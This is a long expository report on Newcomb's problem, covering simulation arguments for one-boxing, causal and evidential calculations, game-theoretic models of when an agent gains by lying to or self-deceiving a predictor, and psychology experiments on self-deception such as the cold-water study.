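In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what it would take to predict your choice. He imagines a participant who gets annoyed with the predictor and remembers being scolded by a counsellor for hiding candy bars at summer camp. The participant counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. The predictor has to know about the camp to foresee this. Aaronson calls such a prediction "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can make it can predict anything else about you.

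Aaronson concludes that the predictor must run a simulation detailed enough to be a copy of you. Pinching yourself won't show that you are the original, because the copy pinches itself too. If you are the copy, your choice determines, without backward causation, whether the predictor puts the million in the real box. He therefore recommends one-boxing. He returned to the problem in a lecture on free will, *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, and in a 2013 book.

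Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives the same argument, which he reached independently. He had written a paper on it twenty years earlier, but *Mind* rejected it. He also uses the argument to answer Nozick, who imagined a friend who can see into both boxes and would want you to take both, whatever she sees. Neal replies that if you are the copy, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise one-boxing. This reply works only if the friend can't tell whether she is in a simulation either, because a friend who knew she was looking at the real boxes would still recommend taking both.

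### The causal calculation

Neal (2026) analyzes a case in which the predictor simulates the participant once and fills the box according to the copy's choice. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real participant or the copy, and either way it wants the real participant to have the money.

| | The agent is the real participant | The agent is the copy |
|---|---|---|
| What its choice affects | Which boxes the participant takes | Whether the predictor puts in the million |
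| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The expected gain from one-boxing is then

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT recommends one-boxing here by its usual rule, because the copy's choice has a causal effect on the box. Two-boxing no longer dominates, since it is worse if the agent is the copy. The expected gain from one-boxing is the same whatever the other instance of the agent does, so it depends on how reliably the predictor acts on the copy's choice but not on how often the two instances agree. If the predictor fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, the copy's choice is worth $980,000, and the expected gain falls to $489,500.

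Under EDT, one-boxing gains $999,000 × r, or $989,010 at the usual accuracy. Neal explains that this is about twice the gain under CDT because CDT counts the effect of only one instance's choice. There are two instances, and if both one-box instead of two-boxing, the total gain is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) distinguish the simulation argument from FDT and similar theories. Unlike an agent that follows FDT, an agent in the simulation argument can influence either its physical choice or the prediction, but never both.

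### Whether the copy has thoughts of its own

Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A detailed enough simulation of a person would then be conscious. Someone who rejects this view might think that the simulation is a "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no experiences, and so be certain that they aren't the simulation. Neal thinks they should treat the prediction like one made from categories and take both boxes. But the zombie would go through the same reasoning, including "I am conscious, so I must be real", and also take both boxes, so the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. A causal theorist can accept this outcome, as they do in the standard problem, but the simulation no longer gives them a reason to one-box.

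Several commenters on Aaronson's post doubted that the predictor needs a copy of you. One argued that it has to forecast only which boxes you take, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling. Another commenter objected that people have limited computing power and can't make a choice depend on any part of their experience they like. Aaronson then claimed only that the predictor has to reproduce whatever might affect the choice, at least while you are thinking about the boxes.

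The first commenter also imagined that Aaronson's solution had become famous. The predictor would then only have to check whether you knew the argument and accepted it. That takes no simulation, so you could be confident that you were real, and two-boxing would be better. The objection is good because the argument persuades people to one-box only if they think they are hard to predict, and accepting it makes them easier to predict.

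Cooper and colleagues also consider letting the agent identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate the agent. They suggest that whether an agent should identify with something might depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If so, perhaps an agent whose act always matches the prediction should treat the prediction as a copy of itself. This seems to stretch the argument too far, because an agent that is weighing arguments knows it isn't a card with "one box" written on it, even if the card matches its choice perfectly.

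### Whether one half is the right probability

Neal gets one half by assuming that nothing the agent knows, including its own decision, indicates which instance it is. The exact figure hardly matters with a million dollars at stake, because one-boxing is better whenever the agent's probability of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001.

The figure matters more when the prizes are closer together. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. This makes its predictions 75% accurate.

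The agent's position resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. *Halfers* think she should still give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, since she knew she would wake in either case. *Thirders* say 1/3, because only a third of such wakings follow heads. By the same reasoning, a halfer facing the boxes puts the chance of being the copy at 1/4, and a thirder puts it at 1/3.

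Both would one-box for a million dollars. But suppose that the opaque box holds either $2,500 or nothing. The expected gain from one-boxing under CDT is then:

Halfer: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

Thirder: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $167

An agent that could commit before the coin toss would choose one-boxing, which is worth $1,875 on average, compared with $1,625 for two-boxing. This matches the thirder's choice but not the halfer's. Cooper and colleagues cite a general result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that the best advance plan is always compatible with CDT and thirding if the world depends on the agent's policy only through exact copies of the agent.

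It is also unclear whether we can always count the instances. Neal asks whether running an artificial agent and its duplicate on two computers, in identical artificial environments, would create one conscious being or two. If it would create two, a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also contain two. If it would create one, asking which instance the agent is has no clear meaning. The agent's choice might then have both effects, in which case one-boxing would gain the full $999,000.

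### Whether the copy cares about the real participant

The simulated copy will never spend the money, and the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses. Neal accepts that if the copy would not care about the real participant, the agent should choose as if it were the real participant. CDT would then recommend two-boxing as usual.

But he thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are almost identical to the real participant's and the copy is never sure it isn't the real participant. He even doubts that the attitude is coherent, because what counts as "me" changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about "me" in such a narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future. In 2006 he also suggested that the participant might have planned all along to give the money to charity. Aaronson simply assumes the aim is to maximise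 the earnings of the "you" in the real world.

The comparison with one's future self isn't decisive. My future self will remember what I am doing now, but the real participant will remember nothing of the copy's deliberation, so I can consistently care about my future self and not about the real participant.

However, the copy needs to care only a little about the real participant's money. If the agent is equally likely to be the copy or the real participant, one-boxing is better as long as the copy values a dollar for the real participant more than the real participant values a tenth of a cent. An agent that cares only about money it will receive itself doesn't meet this condition, so the argument fails for it.

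### Whether it is still Newcomb's problem

In the standard problem, participants know that the boxes are already full or empty when they choose. An agent that might be the copy doesn't know this, which conflicts with Neal's condition that participants know the setup. He thinks that if we insist on this condition, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible, because such accuracy requires simulation. If we relax it, the problem is possible, but EDT and CDT both recommend one-boxing, so we can't use it to decide between them.

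Neal argues that the appeal of one-boxing when the predictor is almost never wrong doesn't count against causal decision theory. Evidential decision theorists can reply that many people would also one-box if the predictor were 90% accurate, and Neal doesn't think a predictor needs to simulate the agent to be that accurate.

The agreement between the theories also depends on the agent not knowing which instance it is. Suppose the simulation contains flaws that the copy can notice. A causal decision theorist should one-box after noticing a flaw and two-box otherwise. The predictor would then predict one-boxing for every such agent, and the real agents would all two-box and leave with $1,001,000. Neal notes that such a predictor would not be very accurate.

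Simulation also changes CDT's advice in Newcomb insurance, a two-stage problem from Arif Ahmed's 2014 book. The opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the other box is empty. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. One-boxing and betting on the predictor yields $125 if the predictor expected one-boxing and −$75 if it expected two-boxing. Two-boxing and betting against the predictor yields $50 more in each case. Ahmed objects that a causal decision theorist will still bet on a reliable predictor at the second stage, and so will follow a plan that was certain to pay $50 less than another.

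But an agent that might be the copy risks emptying the box if it two-boxes. Suppose it expects the other instance to one-box and bet on the predictor. Doing the same yields $125. Switching to the other plan yields $175 if the agent is real but costs the real participant $75 if it is the copy, for an average of $50. Neal finds that, of the four possible plans, only one-boxing and betting on the predictor is ratifiable.

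### Randomising against several simulations

A predictor that can't simulate the agent perfectly might run several simulations, with some randomness in each, and go with the majority. Neal analyses the case of three simulations in which the only variation comes from the agent's own decision to randomise. Suppose that the real participant and all three copies one-box with probability p. At least two of the copies one-box with probability

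q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

so the real participant's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when p is about 0.99983. This is eight cents more than always one-boxing pays, but the gain is larger when the prizes are closer in size. If the opaque box can hold $10,000 instead of a million, the best p is about 0.983 and the gain is about $8.43.

Randomising helps because the majority doesn't change if only one copy two-boxes. If each instance two-boxes 1% of the time, the real participant gets the extra $1,000 in 1% of cases but loses the million only when two or more copies two-box, which happens in about 0.03% of cases. With a single simulation, the participant loses the million whenever the copy two-boxes, so randomising has no advantage.

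The agent can reach the same value of p from its own point of view. It has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being a copy. A copy's choice makes a difference only if the other two copies disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

−1/4 × $1,000 + 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

This is zero at the best p. If p is slightly higher, two-boxing becomes better, and if p is slightly lower, one-boxing does, so an agent that reconsiders will return to the same value. Neal concludes that we shouldn't think of the real participant and the copies as one person who must make a single choice. This counts against Aaronson's view that a perfect simulation of you is you.

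The same formula also makes CDT's advice less certain than it was with one simulation. If the agent expects every instance to two-box, the other copies never disagree, and two-boxing is worth $250 more on average than one-boxing. Always two-boxing is therefore stable too, although it leaves the real participant with only $1,000. A CDT agent needs a further rule to choose between the two stable policies. In his discussion of Newcomb insurance, Neal follows Arntzenius in choosing the stable policy with the highest expected payoff. Here that would be the policy of almost always one-boxing.

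Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to any part of the world that depends continuously on the agent's policy, using simulations to represent the dependence at least approximately. But when the dependence has sudden jumps, they find problems in which no reasonable view about which instance the agent is will always make CDT compatible with the best advance plan.

### Extracting the answer without running the deliberation

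The argument gives no reason to one-box if the predictor doesn't reproduce the agent's thinking. A scanner might detect an intention, or a probe might find a signal that usually precedes one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that examines the agent's DNA at birth. None of these predictors contains a deliberating copy that the agent might be, so CDT recommends two-boxing however accurate they are.

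An agent that isn't sure how the predictor works may still have a reason to one-box. Suppose it gives probability v to the predictor running one faithful simulation of it, and otherwise expects a scan that makes no copy. Under CDT, a thirder should then one-box if v is above 0.1%, and a halfer if v is above about 0.2%. Neal considers simulation of human thought far beyond present technology, so a person facing an actual scanner might reasonably set v low enough to two-box. A computer program is easy to copy, so it has much less reason to set v that low.

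A predictor might reproduce only part of the agent's reasoning, which is more than a simple scan but less than a full simulation. Neal says it is hard to know whether a simulation can be too detailed to resemble a prediction from categories but not detailed enough to be conscious. If such a simulation is possible, functional decision theory (FDT) would recommend one-boxing in a case where Neal's simulation argument doesn't apply.

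*Outside the Box*, an article from the physics research organisation FQXi, describes counterfactual quantum computation, in which one infers the result of a computation without performing it. Applied to Newcomb's problem, this suggests that the predictor could learn what a simulation of the agent would choose without creating a conscious copy. If this were possible for something as complex as a person, near-perfect accuracy would not require a copy. The agent could then be certain that it was real, and CDT would again recommend two-boxing.

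## What an agent has reason to say about itself

An agent that follows CDT, is certain it is real and intends to take both boxes would like the predictor to expect it to take only one. If the predictor considers what agents say before it fills the box, this agent has a reason to say that it will one-box. CDT counts this reason because the report helps cause the prediction.

Only agents that will two-box have this reason to lie. One-boxers and two-boxers both want the million to be in the box, but one-boxers make the most money by telling the truth.

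How much an agent gains by lying depends on what evidence the predictor uses besides the agent's statements. The four cases below keep the payoffs of the running example and assume that the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. The calculations about the boxes are original to this report, and the cited sources supply only the general models.

### When the predictor hears only the report

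Suppose that the predictor can't scan anyone and must rely on what the agents say about themselves. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because making them doesn't in itself affect anyone's payoff. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT that cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.) If the listener has two possible actions and the speaker prefers the same one whatever the truth is, no equilibrium is informative.

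Every agent in Newcomb's problem has a motive to say "one box", so the predictor learns nothing from hearing it and has to rely on how often people in general one-box.

A milder conflict of interest leaves some room for communication. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that communication is more informative when the speaker's and listener's preferences are more alike. Suppose the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to guess it exactly, and the speaker wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. By the formulas in Wolitzky's lecture, the speaker can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The listener then guesses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. The cutoff is 0.3 because a speaker with that number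 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the speaker wants the guess to be 0.25 too high, it can convey nothing.

Even a speaker who is very biased on one question can be credible on another. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good the buyer takes, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an agent has no reason to mislead the predictor about anything that doesn't affect its chance of the million.

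### When the scan decides

Suppose the predictor relies entirely on a perfect scan of the agent's internal state, S. The agent's words then make no difference to what is in the box, so it gains nothing by lying. If lying has any downside, such as discomfort or the effort of keeping up a story, the agent should tell the truth.

An agent also has no motive to lie when the scan is right only 60% of the time, provided that the predictor ignores what agents say. The agent's report then has no influence on the prediction, however accurate the scan is.

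Even a small chance of being believed can end this honesty if the agent has little reason to avoid lying. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) considers a listener who sometimes learns the truth directly, whatever the speaker says. The speaker's words affect the listener only in the remaining cases, so the speaker chooses them as if nobody could check. Suppose the scanner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down, in which case the predictor believes the agent instead. A two-boxer then gains $1,000 on average by lying. If it would give up only $1 to avoid lying, it will be honest only when that chance is below one in a million.

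### When the predictor uses both

A predictor with an imperfect scan might combine the scan result with what the agent says. Suppose half of all agents will one-box, and all of them say so. Let h be the share of two-boxers who admit they will two-box, and suppose the rest lie. Suppose also that the scan is equally accurate whether or not the agent is lying.

An agent that says it will two-box must be telling the truth, since one-boxers never say this. The predictor should leave the opaque box empty even if the scan indicates one-boxing.

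It is harder to know what to do when the agent says "one box" and the scan indicates two-boxing. Take 1,000 agents of each kind and a scan accuracy of 0.99. The scan misreads 10 of the one-boxers. It correctly identifies 990 of the two-boxers, of whom 990 × (1 − h) lie. The predictor should believe the agent rather than the scan only if the first group is larger than the second. In general, this requires

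1 − r > r × (1 − h), or h > (2r − 1) / r.

If h is above this cutoff, a lie always gets the two-boxer the million. If h is below it, a lie gets the million only when the scan makes a mistake. Admitting the truth gives up even that chance, so the two-boxer still does better by lying.

| Scan accuracy | Cutoff for h | Gain from lying below the cutoff | Gain from lying above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.33 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
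| 0.90 | 0.89 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

A lie can therefore overturn a contrary 99% scan only if the predictor thinks about 99% of two-boxers are honest. A lie can overturn a 60% scan if the predictor thinks more than a third of them are honest.

Successful lies make this trust harder to sustain. Suppose that the scan is 60% accurate and that h, the share of two-boxers who are honest, is 0.5. Liars get $1,001,000 and honest two-boxers get $1,000. If a tenth of the remaining honest two-boxers start lying each year because of this difference, h falls to 0.45, 0.405, 0.365 and then 0.328. In the fourth year it is below one third, and a predictor that tracks h will follow the scan whenever the scan and the report disagree. Lying is still worth $400,000, so h keeps falling, and if nobody minds lying, it eventually reaches zero. Everyone then says "one box",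 and the predictor again relies on the scan alone.

Some honesty can survive if people dislike lying enough, and a more accurate scan makes it easier to sustain. Suppose that every two-boxer would give up the same sum to avoid telling a lie, and that the scan is 99% accurate. If the sum is below $10,000, they all lie. If it is above $1,000,000, they are all honest. In between, h, the share who are honest, settles at the cutoff of about 0.99. If h were higher, a lie would be worth $1,000,000 and more people would lie, and if it were lower, a lie would be worth only $10,000 and more people would be honest. At the cutoff, the predictor has no reason to prefer the scan to the agent's word, so it can side with the agent just often enough to keep two-boxers indifferent between lying and telling the truth. With a 60% scan, they all lie unless the sum exceeds $400,000, and between $400,000 and $1,000,000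 only a third are honest.

Kartik (2009, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*) analyzes a related model in which a lie is worse for the speaker the further it is from the truth. Most speakers in the model still exaggerate, but only to a limited extent.

The agent's words can still help a predictor that has a scanner, but only when the agent admits that it will two-box. If 90% of two-boxers admit this and the scan is 99% accurate, the predictor is right about 99.9% of two-boxers. It is right about only 99% of one-boxers, because a one-boxer whom the scan misreads looks the same as a two-boxer who lies.

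A listener's own evidence can also keep a speaker from being truthful. In *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, Ishida and Shimizu (2009) study two people with imperfect evidence about which of two actions is right. Both want the right action, but each gets a small private benefit from a different one. Suppose the speaker's evidence is 90% accurate and the private benefit is worth a fifth as much as getting the action right. If the listener has no evidence, the speaker can be truthful. By their formula, however, truthful communication breaks down once the listener's own evidence is more than about 86% accurate. A listener just above that threshold would do better without its evidence, because it could then follow an honest speaker who is right 90% of the time.

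This happens because the speaker's words change the decision only when they conflict with the listener's evidence. The speaker's and listener's evidence then nearly cancel out, so the speaker loses little by recommending the action it prefers. *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) also describes a case in which the listener's own knowledge improves communication, because the speaker's message helps the listener judge how reliable that knowledge is. For example, if a scanner broke without anyone noticing, an agent that honestly contradicted its reading could alert the predictor to the fault.

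### When the agent can change what the scan finds

If the agent can change S before the scan, as well as its words, it may have less reason to lie. Becoming a one-boxer is worth $979,000 to a two-boxer facing a 99% scan, compared with the $10,000 that a lie gains while the predictor still trusts the scan over the agent. Besides brain activity, the change could also affect eye movements and body language, which Sjölander mentions as things that an agent's decision theory might influence and a predictor might measure.

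The agent could become a one-boxer, or it could put itself in a state that the scanner reads as one-boxing and then take both boxes. Successful faking gains only $1,000 more than a real change, so the real change is better if faking lowers the chance of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. An agent with complete control over its internal state therefore has very little reason to fake.

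People have much less control over themselves than this. Someone might convince herself that she will one-box and still be disposed to take both boxes, so that her report is sincere but wrong.

A perfect lie detector couldn't catch a self-deceived agent, because it compares what people say with what they believe. Suppose half of all agents will one-box, and a quarter of the two-boxers have convinced themselves that they will too. The other two-boxers tell the truth, because they know the detector would expose a lie. Then 80% of the agents who say "one box" will take one box, so the predictor fills the box for all of them, and the self-deceived two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. In the earlier formula for scan accuracy, self-deception lowers t, the probability that the state the predictor reads leads to the matching act.

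*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* proposes that a signal is deceptive if it makes the listener's beliefs less accurate and benefits the sender, whether or not the sender intends to deceive. When a self-deceived two-boxer says "one box", the predictor's probability that she will two-box falls from 50% to 20%, and she gets the million. Her report is deceptive by this definition, even though she believes it.

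### Trivers's theory of self-deception

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves for much the same reason. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he argued that if animals get better at spotting deception, natural selection should favour some self-deception. An animal unaware of its own motives doesn't show the small signs that reveal a lie.

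William von Hippel and Trivers extended the theory in a 2011 article. They added that lying takes mental effort, because a liar has to keep both the truth and the story in mind, and that people punish an honest mistake less severely than a lie. There are other ways to hide the signs of lying. Poker players wear hats and sunglasses to conceal their faces, as Balbuzanov points out in *Lies and Consequences* (2019).

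One objection is that most people are bad at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguish lies from truths only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If lies are so hard to detect, liars hardly need to deceive themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that the experiments underestimate people's ability because they mostly involve unimportant lies between strangers who can't question each other.

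Another objection is that self-deception may be useless or harmful to the self-deceiver. False beliefs can lead to bad decisions, as when someone who overrates his strength picks a fight. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen has argued that self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind and that natural selection didn't favour it for its own sake. If so, a person might deceive himself about the boxes without becoming any more convincing to the predictor.

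Philosophers also disagree about what self-deception is. On one view, part of the mind knows the truth and hides it from the rest. Alfred Mele argues that self-deception doesn't require this, since a person can end up with a false belief because her wishes bias how she handles the evidence.

A self-deceived agent may still know unconsciously that it will two-box, and a predictor's scanner might find that knowledge. If biased thinking has left no such knowledge, the scanner can still succeed by reading the disposition that will produce the act. In Trivers's theory, people judge one another mainly by outward signs of conscious deceit, so self-deception can help to fool them. Self-deception doesn't help against a scanner that reads the disposition, unless it also changes that disposition.

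### Reports that form an intention

A report can also help to make itself true. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what the man bought, the detective should correct the record, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake may lie in what the man bought. A prediction based on a scan is like the detective's record. "I will one-box" can be more like the shopping list, because the speaker may be deciding what to do as well as forecasting it.

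Suppose an undecided agent has an even chance of being in a one-boxing state when the predictor scans it, but an 80% chance if it first announces that it will one-box. The announcement is then worth 0.3 × $979,000 = $293,700, even if the predictor never hears it. Both CDT and EDT recommend making it. The agent isn't misreporting an existing plan, because it doesn't have one yet.

As the toxin puzzle shows, the benefit of having an intention may not be enough to enable a person to form it. Announcing an intention is more likely to work if the agent dislikes breaking its word, or if other people will hold the agent to it. The announcement also has to come before the scan.

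### Reports to other people

The agent may also talk to people who have nothing to do with filling the box. Suppose a friend wants to bet on what the agent will do and offers it $500 if the bet wins. Both then want the friend to be right. Wolitzky notes that when speaker and listener have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker tells the whole truth.

If the predictor overhears the conversation before filling the box, a two-boxer may lie to the friend too. Telling the truth would earn $500 but give up at least $10,000, even if the scan is 99% accurate. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the agent can be honest again, unless it expects to face another predictor who may hear about the conversation. A friend who knows the agent well might see through the lie, since most people are translucent.

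A second listener can also make the agent more honest. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that adding an audience can increase or reduce honesty. Suppose a philosophy department is also listening and offers a job worth $50,000 to anyone who says they will two-box. Lying to the predictor now costs a two-boxer $50,000. With a 99% scan, that cost is in the range where about 99% of two-boxers admit the truth. One-boxers won't claim to be two-boxers to get the job, because they would lose their chance of the million.

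### Detecting lies

A lie detector responds only if the agent says something false, so it detects nothing when the agent stays silent. A scan of S can read the agent's state whether or not the agent speaks.

Min and Ederer find that a lie detector can even lead to more lying. In their model, the speaker chooses a reporting rule in advance and has to stick to it, and the listener knows the rule. A company that programs agents before they meet the predictor would be in this position. Suppose that a third of its agents will one-box, that the company wants as many full boxes as possible, and that the predictor fills the box if one-boxing is at least 50% likely. Their formulas then give the following results:

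| Chance of catching a lie | Two-boxers who lie | One-boxers who lie | Boxes filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 53% |

Without a detector, the company makes half of its two-boxers say "one box". These liars and the one-boxers who say "one box" each make up a third of all its agents, so the predictor is barely willing to believe the report. When a detector catches some of the liars, the remaining "one box" reports become more believable, and the company can make more two-boxers lie. The detector helps the predictor only if it catches more than half of all lies.

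With a stronger detector, the company also makes some one-boxers say that they will two-box. Catching this lie proves that the agent is a one-boxer, while the lies that the detector misses make "two box" ambiguous enough for the predictor to fill the box. The company is still worse off with the better detector because the predictor leaves more boxes empty.

These results depend on the speaker being bound by its rule, whereas an ordinary agent can decide what to say when the predictor asks. Min and Ederer contrast their findings with those of Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, who studied speakers without such a commitment and found that lie detection reduces lying. If the speaker is only sometimes bound, a better detector can leave the listener worse off, because past a certain point the speaker starts to lie in a way that cancels out the detector's help.

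Vague answers can defeat the detector completely. In Min and Ederer's model, the company could program its agents to say "I will take one box or both", which is never false. All the one-boxers and half of the two-boxers would say this, and the predictor would be no better off than it would be without a detector.

Balbuzanov reaches a more favourable conclusion about lie detection and vague answers, but for speakers whose interests partly agree with the listener's. With such speakers, complete honesty can be an equilibrium even if the detector catches fewer than half of all lies. If speakers must make precise claims, this is possible only when the probability of detection is in a middle range or the detector is perfect. When the detector is very good but not perfect, some speakers can gain by telling a lie they expect it to catch, because they like how the listener responds to a detected lie.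 If vague claims are allowed, complete honesty is possible with any sufficiently good detector.

A two-boxer doesn't share the predictor's interest in an accurate prediction, so Balbuzanov's result doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem. Min and Ederer note that this kind of conflict of interest is why complete honesty is never an equilibrium in their model.

The kinds of mistakes the detector makes also matter. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) describes detectors that can both miss lies and raise false alarms. Detectors that catch a high proportion of lies encourage honesty, but deceivers sometimes benefit from an accurate detector. One possible reason is that a lie becomes more convincing when a trusted detector fails to flag it.

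### Which predictors can trust a report

An agent's report about itself is least reliable when the predictor will act on it and has little other evidence. A more accurate scan reduces what the agent can gain by lying, but the agent still has a motive to lie if admitting that it plans to take both boxes could make the predictor leave empty a box it would otherwise have filled. Even a sincere report may be wrong about what the agent will do, and a predictor that reads only beliefs or conscious intentions may repeat the error. It can avoid much of this problem by reading the disposition that produces the act.

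A predictor that ignores agents' reports gives them no reason to lie, but it also gains nothing when they are honest. If it starts to use the reports, they have a reason to lie again. The predictor could instead seal its prediction, then ask the agent in private, with a guarantee that no later predictor will hear the answer. The answer would come too late to improve that prediction, but if the answer conflicted with the scan, the agent's eventual choice would show which was right.

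## Experiments on self-deception and self-report

An agent asked in private what it is disposed to do, after the predictor has sealed its prediction, has no reason to lie, but its answer is useful only if it knows. Psychologists have studied this kind of self-knowledge by giving people the chance to perform an act that reveals a fact about their health or character without changing it. Someone who wants good news has a motive to perform the act, much as EDT gives an agent a reason to one-box.

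### The cold-water experiment

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes even when the acts don't cause those outcomes. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. The students thought they were in a study of athletics, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023).

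*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes the procedure. Each student first stayed in the water until the pain became unbearable. The experimenters then told the students a false story that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens life, makes it less pleasant, and affects how well a person tolerates cold after exercise. In one version of the story, a bad heart increases tolerance, and in the other, it decreases tolerance. Each student heard one version and saw charts of how long people with each type of heart live. The students then rode an exercise bike for a minute and returned to the water.

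The Stanford University News Service reported that most students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed to be healthier. Exercise alone can't explain this, because it would have moved both groups in the same direction. When the experimenters asked the students whether they had tried to change their tolerance, 29 said no and nine said yes, according to PsyBlog. It also reports that 60% of those who said no concluded that they had the healthier heart, compared with 20% of those who said yes.

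A student who knows that she held on longer to get a healthy result has no reason to find the result reassuring. In the causal graph, her intervention on her tolerance cuts the arrow from her heart to the result. Most of the nine who admitted trying seem to have understood this. But for a student who thought she had not influenced the result, it was still evidence about her heart.

The difference between deniers and admitters is based on very few people. If the percentages stand for 17 of the 29 deniers and two of the nine admitters, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time. It is also hard to tell which denials were false, because tolerance varies from one attempt to the next and about half of the students might have moved in the healthier direction without trying. The experiment is good evidence that some students changed their behaviour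 to get good news, but any particular denier may have been telling the truth.

Other studies have found similar changes. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec report that people change their answers to personality questionnaires, the way they solve problems and their pledges to charity when doing so would be a good sign about themselves.

### Whether the deniers held two beliefs

Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of the deniers believed they hadn't tried to change their tolerance, but unconsciously believed they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, thinks the unconscious belief is unnecessary. On his account, wanting a healthy heart led the students to change their tolerance and to believe they weren't doing so on purpose. He compares them to a woman who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love, but believes she is enrolling only because she wants to be a lawyer. Her wish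 for their love can cause her decision without her believing, even unconsciously, that it does.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that the students manufactured evidence, which goes beyond interpreting it in a biased way. Whatever changed their tolerance had to register both their natural limit and the one they displayed. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the students believed they were trying. The process that kept an arm in the water could have registered the difference without producing a belief about it.

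The dispute matters for the scanner because a scan might find a true belief that the agent is unaware of. The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim looked for such beliefs by playing people recordings of voices. People who failed to recognise their own voice often showed the skin response that usually goes with recognising it. Mele doubts that a skin response amounts to a belief. He also notes that other researchers got similar results with the voices of acquaintances, so the response might show only that a voice was familiar.

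A stroke patient whom Mijović-Prelec and colleagues studied in 1994 provides stronger evidence that what people say can differ from what their brains have registered. The patient seemed unaware of details on the left side of the visual field. When the researchers asked whether a target was present, the patient answered no when one was on the left, and did so much faster than when there was no target. The speed suggests that the patient's brain had detected the target and stopped searching for it. Someone who measured the response times could have learned more than the answers conveyed. But this was one person with brain damage, so the case shows only that such a difference is possible, not how common it is.

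### Treating one's own choice as an observation

In 2009 York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman argued that people ordinarily think of their choices as interventions. If all the students in the cold-water study had thought this way, none would have found their results reassuring. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) suggested that people who deceive themselves intervene but treat the act as something they have merely observed. They expected this only when the situation is vague enough to allow either view of the act.

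Four experiments tested the idea by asking people to track dots as quickly as they could. Participants were told that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. Self-deception appeared only when the feedback on their performance was vague rather than precise.

An agent in front of the boxes can't be vague about its act in this way, because it takes either one box or two. It can more easily deceive itself about its intentions, or about how hard it has tried to become a one-boxer. The experiments therefore suggest that self-deception is more likely before the scan than when the agent chooses, although none of them involved a predictor.

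Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, developed the idea into a mixed-belief model. In this model, people divide their belief between two explanations of an act: they chose it freely, or something outside their conscious control produced it. When they aren't sure how much each contributed, they can give more weight to the explanation that suits them.

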